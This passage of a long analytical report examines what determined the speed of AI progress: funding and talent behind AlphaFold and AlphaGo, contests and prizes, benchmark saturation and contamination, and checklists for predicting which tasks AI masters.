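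This is one competitor's opinion, and he left it out of the peer-reviewed version of his review, AlQuraishi (2019), *AlphaFold at CASP13*. His own comparison with drug companies shows that money was not enough. The companies had far more employees than DeepMind and a stronger commercial interest in proteins. Some also had private collections of measured structures that rivalled the public archive, but the companies had spent almost nothing on prediction methods.

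DeepMind also drew on academic expertise. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, has 19 authors, including David Jones, who had published one of the early methods for finding positions that change together.

### What the money paid for

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's TPU chips for several weeks. AlQuraishi calls that a lot by academic standards, but at Google's public rental prices it would have cost only roughly $100,000. The failed experiments must have cost more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If DeepMind's ratio was similar, the compute for AlphaFold 2 would have cost around $1 million in total, not counting salaries.

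More compute can't explain most of the gain. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6.7 more points on CASP's scale. At that rate, DeepMind's 27-point improvement on the hardest proteins would have needed about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2018, a far larger increase than 128 chips could supply.

DeepMind got AlphaFold's most expensive input for free, because AlphaFold learned from the measured protein structures in the public Protein Data Bank. The archive's managers estimate that measuring an average structure again would cost about $100,000, which puts the cost of replacing the whole collection above $10 billion.

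Once DeepMind had shown the problem was solvable, others caught up quickly. Researchers at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, less than eight months after the contest, and it performed nearly as well as AlphaFold 2. They had started with little more than DeepMind's conference talk, which AlQuraishi criticised for its lack of detail. But their laboratory was one of the largest in the field, so its success does not show that a small group could have done the same.

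AlQuraishi then helped lead a full reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained their own version from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. A version trained on about 10,000 protein chains, under a tenth of the full set, did almost as well in the first stage of training as one trained on all the data. With only 1,000 chains, the model was roughly as accurate as the first AlphaFold.

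This suggests that AlphaFold 2's design mattered more than the recent growth of the archive, which had passed 10,000 structures by about 2000. But AlphaFold 2 might not have been possible then, because even the versions trained on 1,000 chains needed modern chips and compared each protein with its relatives in huge databases of amino-acid sequences, most of which biologists collected later.

DeepMind was roughly six years ahead of the runner-up in 2020, judging by AlQuraishi's forecasts. He had expected the field to reach about the runner-up's level in 2022 and AlphaFold 2's level near the end of the decade. But the runner-up's result is an imperfect guide to how the field would have done without DeepMind, because DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold well enough in 2018 for many groups to copy it. By 2022 the most successful entries all built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After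 AlphaFold*.

### Draughts and Go

Draughts is an example of how neglect can slow progress. In 1962 Arthur Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey. IBM's newsletter described Nealey as one of the country's foremost players, but according to the history that AI Impacts quotes, he was not. He did not win the Connecticut championship until four years later, and no recognised master had ever won that event. Many people still concluded that computers had mastered draughts, and little serious work followed for a quarter of a century, apart from a program at Duke University in the 1970s.

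Jonathan Schaeffer and a few colleagues at the University of Alberta started work on Chinook in 1989. A year later it finished second to Marion Tinsley in the United States championship. Tinsley beat it in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws, and in 1994 they drew six games before he withdrew because of illness. Chinook therefore went from the start of development to the world title in five of the 38 years that the crossing took.

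Much of that speed came from computing power that had become available but that draughts programs had not yet used. If the compute available for draughts grew as fast as it did for chess programs, it increased about 6,000-fold between 1962 and 1989. Chinook's makers used this compute to search deeply and to work out in advance the result of every position with only a few pieces left.

The computers of the 1960s were too slow for neglect to explain the whole delay in draughts, but some of it was probably avoidable. Draughts has far fewer possible positions than chess, yet programs reached the level of the best human players only three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. A small university team was enough to get them there, so draughts seems to have lacked attention more than money.

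Before AlphaGo, computer Go had plenty of attention but few resources. Grace listed 14 leading programs in 2013, nine written by individuals or pairs and five by university groups. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that the program used roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue. DeepMind had also hired people from the small groups. David Silver had worked on MoGo, and Aja Huang had written a champion Go program.

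The same change did not happen in chess. Grace notes that one man, Robert Houdart, wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess program in 2013. He said open-source programs and online discussions saved him from having to invent everything himself, so counting his team as one person understates the effort behind Houdini. But Grace found no sign in the ratings that this sharing had sped up chess progress overall.

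### Industry takes over

AI research as a whole has shifted toward company teams like the one that built AlphaGo. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies, alone or with universities, built 62% of the models that led standard benchmarks in 2017 and 91% in 2020.

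Later figures are consistent with this. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 to industry. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI figures showing that the staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

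Large companies took the lead in image recognition midway through its crossing of the human skill range. Three people at the University of Toronto had built AlexNet with two graphics cards, and teams from Google and Microsoft then won the contests of 2014 and 2015. The companies' money may have shortened the crossing but did not start it, because they joined after a cheap experiment had already worked.

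### How much faster does a bigger effort go?

Economists have a standard formula for how research effort turns into progress. In the version that *Estimating Idea Production* applies to software, the growth rate of efficiency is

(dA/dt) / A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency (how little compute a program needs for a given result), I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. λ is usually lower, since people duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.

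For Stockfish, the estimates are 0.48 for β and 0.39 for λ. Under the formula, if effort I is steady, the time needed to get from one level of efficiency to another is proportional to 1/I^λ. Ten times the effort would make progress about 2.5 times as fast (10^0.39), cutting a 20-year job to eight years. Halving the time would take almost six times the effort.

These numbers come from a program that was already superhuman, and they measure effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers ran, not by people's time. They are fairly weak evidence that effort had some effect on progress.

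The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, relates growth in research effort to long-run growth in efficiency. If effort grows steadily by 10% a year and the ratio is 0.8, efficiency eventually grows by about 8% a year. A quick way to estimate the ratio is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For Stockfish, this gives 2.4 (55% divided by 23%), while the full model gives 0.8. The quick estimate is too high because some of the progress would have happened even if testing had not grown.

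Estimates for other software use the number of people publishing papers as the measure of effort.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

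Each row relies on a single figure for the rate of progress. The figure for SAT solvers is especially uncertain because the original study gave only a lower limit on how much algorithms contributed.

The table also gives little information about the effect of suddenly enlarging a team, which depends on λ alone. For computer vision, the estimated range for λ is 0.3 to 6.0. Doubling the number of researchers could therefore make progress anywhere from about 20% faster to more than 60 times as fast, though nobody believes the upper figure. Even with 66 years of data on the whole American economy, the same methods could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

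### Forty-five years of speech recognition

Money did not reliably produce fast progress. Speech recognition was well funded but was not one of the quickest successes. The American defence research agency spent about $15 million on it between 1971 and 1976, including the contest that Sutton describes, and continued to support it later. IBM and Bell Labs maintained research groups for decades. AlQuraishi cites IBM's long work on speech as the kind of investment that drug companies should have made in proteins.

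The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced part of a conventional system with a deep neural network, and its error rate on recorded telephone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2016, 45 years after the government programme began, another Microsoft team reported 5.9%, the same rate as the professional transcribers it had tested.

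Rich organisations did the work both before and after 2011, so the arrival of money can't explain the change of pace. But the method changed after Geoffrey Hinton's students at the University of Toronto developed a new one and brought it to Microsoft, IBM and Google, and graphics processors made it practical. The earlier spending still helped, because it paid for the telephone recordings on which the neural networks trained, much as public money had paid for the Protein Data Bank.

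### Money that follows progress

Investors and laboratories prefer problems that look close to being solved. Progress in a field can therefore speed up just after funding arrives even if the funding had no effect, because the same early success led to both.

AlphaFold partly fits this pattern. DeepMind began working on proteins in 2016, when scores on the contest's hardest proteins were finally rising. That year Xu's group showed that deep learning could improve the predictions, a result that AlQuraishi considers the closest thing the field had to AlexNet. Good timing can explain why the whole field was speeding up. But the academic groups had access to the same results and were still far behind in 2020, so timing can't explain DeepMind's lead.

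The bias can also make spending look less useful than it was. This could happen if a government spends more on a field because progress has stalled, as may have been the case at times with speech recognition. *Estimating Idea Production* acknowledges that bias in either direction could affect its result for Stockfish, since volunteers may donate more computer time when the engine is improving quickly.

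Economists usually deal with this problem by looking for something that changes the amount of effort but has no other connection with progress. *Estimating Idea Production* reports no convincing candidate for chess. Google's advertising income is close to one for proteins, because it grew for reasons unrelated to biology. But DeepMind decided how to spend its share, and it began working on proteins just as the problem started to look tractable.

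## Do prizes, grand challenges and shared benchmarks speed progress?

The protein contest that DeepMind won in 2018 had kept university groups working on one measurable problem since 1994. Contests like this cost their organisers little because most entrants pay for their own work. It is harder to tell whether they speed up progress, since a field with a popular contest usually has other advantages too.

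### The common task method

In a benchmark contest, every team trains on the same examples. A referee scores the entries on a second set that the teams can't see, then publishes the ranking. Because the data are the same, a better score suggests a better method, which the other teams can copy.

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces shared benchmarks to the early 1960s, when several laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and Highleyman offered to mail the resulting 1,800 characters to anyone who covered the cost. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored 19.6% on this set. The new handwriting may have been harder, but until then nobody could have made the comparison. One of the inventors,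 Bledsoe, later trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the first recorded split between training and test data.

The American government adopted the idea after losing faith in language research. In the 1960s John Pierce, also of Bell Labs, attacked work on machine translation and speech recognition as glamorous and unproductive. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, the government funded neither field between 1975 and 1986. Charles Wayne, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, then restarted funding on the condition that teams share data and let a neutral agency score their results. Researchers complained about being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups without DARPA funding were joining in.

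Liberman observed that error rates under this system fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they approach a floor set by the task and the data. At 10% a year, errors halve in about six and a half years.

A test has to be large to detect small improvements. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.13 points with 100,000. A one-point gain could easily be luck on the smaller test but not on the larger one.

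A good shared test lets everyone recognise a breakthrough, but it doesn't guarantee one. Admirers of the common task method point out that machine learning has succeeded mostly in fields that used it, but progress in those fields could still be slow. Speech recognition had used the method for 25 years before a neural network cut the error on telephone calls by a third in 2011. Scores on the hardest proteins hardly moved for about ten years despite a contest every two years.

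### What the prizes achieved

| Prize | Sum | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize, chess, from 1980 | $100,000 | beat the world champion | Deep Blue's makers won it in 1997 |
| Ing Prize, Go, 1985 to 2000 | 40 million Taiwan dollars (over $1 million) | beat a professional without a handicap | expired unclaimed |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, March 2004 | $1 million | drive 142 miles of desert without a driver | the best vehicle covered 7.3 miles |
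| DARPA Grand Challenge, October 2005 | $2 million | the same over 132 miles | five vehicles finished, Stanford University's first |
| Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009 | $1 million | predict film ratings with 10% less error than Netflix's own system | a team that included AT&T researchers won |
| ARC Prize, 2024 and 2025 | $600,000, then $700,000 | score 85% on that year's ARC-AGI puzzles with limited computing | best entries scored about 55% and 24%; unclaimed |
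| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, from 2023 | $5 million | reach gold-medal standard with a publicly shared model | unclaimed at the end of 2025 |

The Fredkin Prize had no visible effect on chess progress. The best programs of 1980 had ratings of around 2,000, according to Grace, who cites growth rates of about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994 and 50 a year from 1985 to 2007. At those rates, programs would have taken 17 to 21 years to match Kasparov's 2,851, reaching it between 1997 and 2001. Deep Blue won at the early end of that range, and its special hardware is enough to explain why. IBM is very unlikely to have designed a chess chip and built 480 of them to win a $100,000 prize.

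The DARPA challenges are better evidence for prizes. The best vehicle in 2004 covered 7.3 miles, and only 19 months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. If a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile and averages 7.3 miles before failing, its chance of completing 132 miles is about one in 70 million. For an even chance, it would have to average 190 miles, 26 times as far. The real vehicles didn't fail so evenly, and 7.3 miles was the best result of 2004 rather than the average, but the gain in reliability was still very large. The sensors, computers and driving software already existed in some form, and the teams had learned from the first race where their vehicles broke down.

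But the desert course had no traffic, and an ordinary driver could have completed it. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. So the prize sped up an early part of AI's progress through the human range of driving skill and recruited people who worked on the rest, which took another 15 years.

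The Netflix contest produced five sixths of its total gain in its first year. The best entry had cut the error by 8.43% after one year, 9.44% after two and 10.06% at the end. The final winner blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never used the full system because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

The rules of the two newest prizes exclude the strongest systems. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles only by using far more computing than the contest allowed, and Google and OpenAI hadn't released the models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. Companies this large don't need the prize money, so any influence these tests have on them probably comes through publicity. The prizes may matter more to small teams working on cheap, open methods.

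### Seventeen stones to thirteen

The Ing Prize included a series of smaller prizes, so it left a record of progress as well as a final result. Each year the best program could challenge strong young players, rated at about 6 dan, with a handicap of extra stones. If it won, the organisers offered a larger sum for winning with a smaller handicap.

The record is uneven partly because the rules lowered the handicap in steps of two stones. The handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three. A program that won with 17 stones but couldn't win with 15 might have needed anything between the two. If the matches measured strength accurately, with no wins or losses due to luck, programs gained between two and six stones in the fast year and less than two in the three flat years combined, so the pace still varied at least threefold.

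The prizes can't explain that variation, since a larger one was always on offer. Programs gained a little under a stone a year over the whole contest, about the same as their average over three decades. The contest ran for at least 13 of the 30 or more years that Grace gives for crossing the human range in Go, but the faster progress came after it ended, with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and neural networks a decade later.

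When the prize expired in 2000, the next step was a win with a nine-stone handicap. At a gain of one stone a year, programs were about a decade from playing the youngsters without a handicap, and further from beating a professional. More money might have attracted more programmers, but the methods they knew could not judge a Go position well, and Coulom's search method would have helped them more than a larger prize.

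### What becomes of most benchmarks

Famous contests are a poor sample, because people forget the ones that nobody entered. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, of which only 51% had results from three or more dates. Publishing a benchmark is evidently not enough to get researchers to work on it.

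They also sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, using only curves with at least five records over at least a year:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A flat curve could mean that systems had reached the highest possible score, that methods had stalled or that researchers had lost interest. Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from its lowest value to its highest, so a rise from 90% to 91% can look the same as one from 20% to 90%. They also estimated that their source held only about a third of published records. Still, the sudden rises are too common to dismiss, and they suggest that scores on a shared test often stay flat until researchers apply a method developed elsewhere.

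Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had launched with a public ranking, compared with none of the unpopular ones. There was no clear difference in how many were part of a competition (10% of the popular datasets and 15% of the unpopular ones). Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones, so the ranking may have been a sign of a well-resourced project rather than the cause of its popularity.

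The same problem affects studies of who sets the records. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) linked around 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the researchers behind them. Long-lasting collaborations between universities and companies such as Google and Facebook dominated the records. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) found that research concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. Popular benchmarks therefore also tend to get money, computers and experienced teams, so the benchmark alone can't explain their fast progress.

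Recent language benchmarks seem to wear out quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 of them and judged 29 to be saturated, meaning that the test could no longer reliably separate the best models. They take the gap between the first and fifth best scores, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and compute

S = exp(−R²)

A benchmark counts as saturated if S is at least 0.7. Suppose the top score is 90%, the fifth is 88% and the test has 10,000 questions. The method replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that huge tests don't dominate the results. The standard error is then 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and S is 0.82, so the test counts as saturated. Without this adjustment, the standard error would be 0.44 points and S would be practically zero.

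The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on that choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The formula itself also partly produces the finding that larger tests last longer. Older benchmarks were somewhat more often saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions.

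### Targets within reach

Organisers want somebody to win eventually, so they tend to choose problems that look difficult but possible. Netflix, for example, asked for a 10% reduction in error rather than 50%. Fast progress after a contest begins may therefore show only that the organisers judged the moment well, as with funding. The Ing prize for Go and the Fredkin prize for chess are a better test because their sponsors fixed the final targets long before anyone could reach them. Progress in the two games shows no clear change of pace when the prizes began.

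The choice of what to measure also affects how fast progress appears. Grace gives the example of speech recognition, where accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the number of settings a system can handle. Systems could improve rapidly in a contest that uses one kind of recording and still fail in a noisy kitchen.

### Tuned to the test

Once a test matters, developers can raise their scores without improving the skill it is meant to measure. Hiding the questions gives some protection, but only until developers can see from the ranking which methods score well. Suppose 1,000 teams enter equally good systems, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test with 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the luckiest entry will score about 84%, and rivals may copy a method that is no better than their own. For the Netflix Prize, the company guarded against this by using half of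 its hidden ratings for the public ranking and the other half to choose the winner. The runner-up was slightly ahead on the public half but tied with the winner on the other half, and lost because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

Coding provides the clearest recent example. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a program tests each proposed repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

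These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a faulty test always rejects a sound repair, a perfect programmer could score at most 84%. A model that remembered the original repair could score higher, because it would know the details that the faulty tests check for. An increase near the top of the scale might therefore reflect better memory of the answers rather than better programming. Akhtar and colleagues cite the audit as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models.

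The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because the audit covered problems that models tended to fail. A model still has to repair hundreds of programs to get near the ceiling, so the audit doesn't mean that progress in coding was an illusion. But its findings do make the last few points useless for measuring the speed of progress.

### When a contest shortens a crossing

Contests seem to help most when the necessary parts already exist but nobody has combined or compared them properly. This was true of the desert vehicles of 2005 and of image recognition in 2012, when every competitor could see from the ImageNet ranking that AlexNet had beaten the next best entry by almost 11 points. Without a common test, the other groups could have blamed the difference on easier photographs and taken longer to change their methods.

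Go programs in the 1990s still lacked a good way to judge positions, and speech recognition before 2011 lacked neural networks and processors that could make full use of the available recordings. Regular tests produced steady gains in both fields but could not supply the missing methods or hardware.

The lack of a regular contest may have slowed progress in computer draughts. A yearly match against recognised masters would have cost very little and quickly corrected the belief that Samuel's program had mastered the game.

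## Can the features of a task predict how fast AI will master it?

Contest organisers have to guess which problems are within reach. Several researchers have tried to improve on guessing by listing the features that make a task easy for AI to learn.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, gave eight criteria for a task that suits machine learning:

1. It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as a photograph into the name of a dog breed.
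2. Large digital collections of examples exist, or somebody can create them.
3. It has clear goals and gives clear feedback.
4. It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. Users can tolerate errors and don't need a provably correct answer.
7. The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
8. It needs no special dexterity or mobility.

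Chess and Go seem to fail the fourth criterion. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception for them because a computer can simulate these games perfectly and so collect millions of correctly labelled examples. But they wrote after AlphaGo's victories, so they were explaining a known result.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, then scored work across the American economy using O\*NET, a database that describes 964 occupations through 18,156 tasks and 2,069 broader work activities. Raters used a rubric of 23 statements about each activity, marking on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement. Machine-learning experts helped to write the statements, according to MIT's *Reinventing jobs*, but the raters were workers on a crowdsourcing website. Ten people scored each activity, according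 to Brynjolfsson's slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* (2020).

The activities scored between 2.38 and 4.48, with an average of 3.47. Occupations were much closer together, with half between 3.40 and 3.50, because most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Some results look odd, such as the third-highest score, 3.89, for morticians and funeral directors. Their work includes comforting grieving families, and the 2017 article had called comforting patients much less suitable for machine learning.

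These scores describe what machine learning could do with the methods of 2018 and don't measure how fast it was improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the rubric would need updating as the methods improved. This makes it less useful for forecasting, because new methods often speed up progress in a field.

### From learnable to checkable

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued in 2025 that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily somebody can verify the answers. He lists five features:

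- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scale: many solutions can be checked at once;
- low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose but years to test. People can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or software tests.

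Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four features, and AI has solved most of them. But he also says a benchmark without these features would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains hardly any tasks that are hard to check, so it can't show that AI learns those more slowly. The claim is also difficult to refute, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If AI keeps failing at an easily checked task, a defender can say the task was not yet possible.

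Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability* by comparing AI with earlier computing. Around 1980, the best guide to which work computers would take over was whether a programmer could specify the steps, as in bookkeeping. He argues that the best guide now is whether an AI system can practise the task, which means it can start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. He expects slower progress on tasks that are creative, strategic or dependent on real-world context, though he allows that models may pick up some of these skills by generalising or imitating people.

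An easy way to check answers helps AI master a task only if developers use it in training. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach contrasts the models' skill at code and mathematics with their mistakes about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Anyone can check that answer, because the car has to be there too, but developers had probably put far less effort into such questions than into code.

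### Six tasks on Wei's scale

Wei gives no numbers, but rough scores make his claim easier to compare with the record. In this table, 2 means a task clearly has the feature, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it hardly does.

| Task | Truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Ranking | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, for proteins already measured | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | no human range; 26 years from the first contest to AlphaFold 2 |
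| Chess | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | crossed in about 49 years |
| Go | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | crossed in more than 30 years |
| ImageNet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | crossed in 3 years |
| Translation, compared automatically with human versions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | no agreed crossing date; neural systems took over within about two years |
| Robotic grasping | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | not crossed |

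ImageNet loses a point for noise because about 6% of its labels are wrong, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Grasping loses points because each attempt in Pinto and Gupta's experiment took about 50 seconds, and running two attempts at once requires a second robot.

The protein score depends on decades of earlier laboratory work. Checking a prediction for a protein that nobody has measured takes a new experiment, so the scores for speed and scale drop to 0. The total then falls from 10 to 6, the same as for grasping.

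Grasping has the lowest score and is the one task AI clearly hasn't mastered, as Wei would expect. But the scores poorly predict how long the other crossings took. Chess scores higher than ImageNet but took 16 times as long. It would also have scored 9 in both 1957, when Bernstein's program played like a beginner, and 2017, when AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The score would have stayed the same because the rules of chess did, even though the methods and computers had changed.

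In the crossing-time formula, (R / b) × d, Wei's features mainly affect b, the gain from each doubling of compute. They don't determine R, the width of the human range, or d, the time compute takes to double. They can raise b only for methods that learn from checked attempts, and most chess programs before 2006 didn't learn this way. The features can therefore predict speed only for a given method and supply of compute. Karpathy's version allows for this, because he claims only that verifiability matters for programs that learn.

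Comparing poker with text summarisation gives Wei's argument more support. Poker has a definite result, whereas people can disagree about what makes a good summary. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first serious program for limit hold'em to 1983 or earlier, above-average play to 1997 and superhuman play to 2015. It reports that summarisation took more than 47 years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, and another 14 to reach an average person's level in 2019. However, summarisation research began at least 25 years earlier, on much slower computers, which explains part of why it took longer.

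Wei and Karpathy were writing about the reinforcement learning of 2025, so the fairest test of their claim is what has happened since. Scores on research-level mathematics have risen rapidly, which fits the claim well, but models have done poorly on the IKEA furniture task, which counts against it.

### Messy tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR looked for features that make a task harder for AI. It noticed that its test tasks were tidier than real work. A program scored every task, none involved other AI agents, and resources were rarely scarce. A single mistake seldom ruined an attempt, and the task environment changed little unless the model acted on it. METR treated departures from these conditions as "messiness" factors. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but they improved at similar rates on messier and tidier ones.

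If AI has a lower success rate on some tasks but improves at the same rate, it will master them after a roughly fixed delay. In METR's example, OpenAI's o1 could complete half of the tasks that take people 39 minutes. If that length doubles every 218 days, models will reach one-month tasks, or 167 working hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting length would add only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8. On METR's evidence, the effect of messiness is more like that of a shorter starting length than a longer doubling time.

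This result can't show whether automatic checking speeds progress, because every task in the main study was scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the trend may be faster than it would be on other tasks.

METR also tested models on six real tasks from its own software project, and the project's maintainers graded the results by hand. Three models did about as well as METR would have predicted from the time outside contractors needed. With only six tasks, this is weak evidence that the lack of an automatic score did not matter much, and it cannot be used to estimate the rate of improvement.

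The same experiment suggests a feature that Wei's list leaves out: how much a worker needs to know about the task's context. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. Someone who knew the code took five minutes, a contractor took 93, and the models made about 30 attempts and failed.

Task length may be a better predictor than any of these features, at least in software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that the time a person needs is a good overall guide to how hard a task is for AI, although the relationship bends between 2 and 30 minutes. If models can now complete half of the tasks of length h, and that length doubles every d months, they should complete half of the tasks of length t after

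log₂(t / h) × d

months. With h at one hour and d at four months, eight-hour tasks are three doublings away, or a year. The formula gives an actual date, which the checklists do not. But the date depends heavily on d, and length can mislead outside software. AI quickly does some things that would take a person an extremely long time, and it has trouble with some simple spatial puzzles.

### What exposure scores measure

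Economists who study AI and jobs often use exposure scores. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) defines exposure as AI's potential to complete an occupation's tasks or reduce the time they take. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the most influential measure of tasks' exposure to language models is a four-class scale that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.

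Unlike the 2018 rubric, which rated whether a machine could learn a task, exposure scores measure what a particular kind of AI can already help with, so they go out of date as models improve. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the four classes but redefines them for the AI agents of 2026, so a task can be reclassified as exposed even if the task itself hasn't changed. Repeated scoring could show the year in which AI reached each task, but only if the definition of success stayed the same.

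The checks on these scores mostly compare one set of opinions with another. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between its scores and an older index across 193 occupations, and calls this external validation. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), two language models independently scored what AI can do, and their scores had a correlation of 0.991. But two raters can agree because they share a mistake, especially if they are language models trained on much of the same text. A systematic review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* found that different methods often reached contradictory conclusions.

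Records of what people use AI for are closer to an outcome. But low use does not prove that AI can't do a task, because people may lack access to AI, it may be costly to fit into their work, or there may be little demand.

### The predictions of 2017

Enough time has passed to compare some of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's judgments with later results.

| Kind of task | Judgment in 2017 | Later evidence |
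|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning that needs background knowledge | poor fit, except in games like chess | wrong for mathematics, where models solve research-level problems |
| Provably correct answers | poor fit | wrong where a proof checker can reject the errors |
| Explaining a decision | weak | partly wrong: models write explanations readily, but these may not describe how they reached the answer |
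| Some sales and customer contact | potentially very good fit | supported: AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers |
| Developing a winning legal strategy | much harder than sorting documents | unclear: success at drafting legal documents doesn't show that a model can win a case |
| Handling objects in unstructured places | poor fit | right so far |

The mistakes mostly involve language models. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell knew that large sets of examples mattered, and they named legal cases as a field where correct answers for training are hard to get. Pretraining partly avoided that problem because it doesn't need such answers. A rater in 2018 who looked for a dataset of good legal arguments would have found little and given the task a low score. The second criterion was sound, but it was hard to tell which tasks would meet it.

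This comparison covers a few broad judgments chosen in hindsight. No one appears to have validated any of these checklists by fixing the scores in advance and then recording when AI mastered each task.

### A test that would count

A convincing test would start with a few hundred tasks drawn at random from a list such as O\*NET, including physical tasks and those with no benchmark. Raters would score each task's features and publish the scores before anyone measured how well AI did. Researchers would also set a human standard for each task, such as work that experts judge to be as good as the median practitioner's without knowing who did it. They would measure AI against the same standard every year, for long enough to include a change in AI methods.

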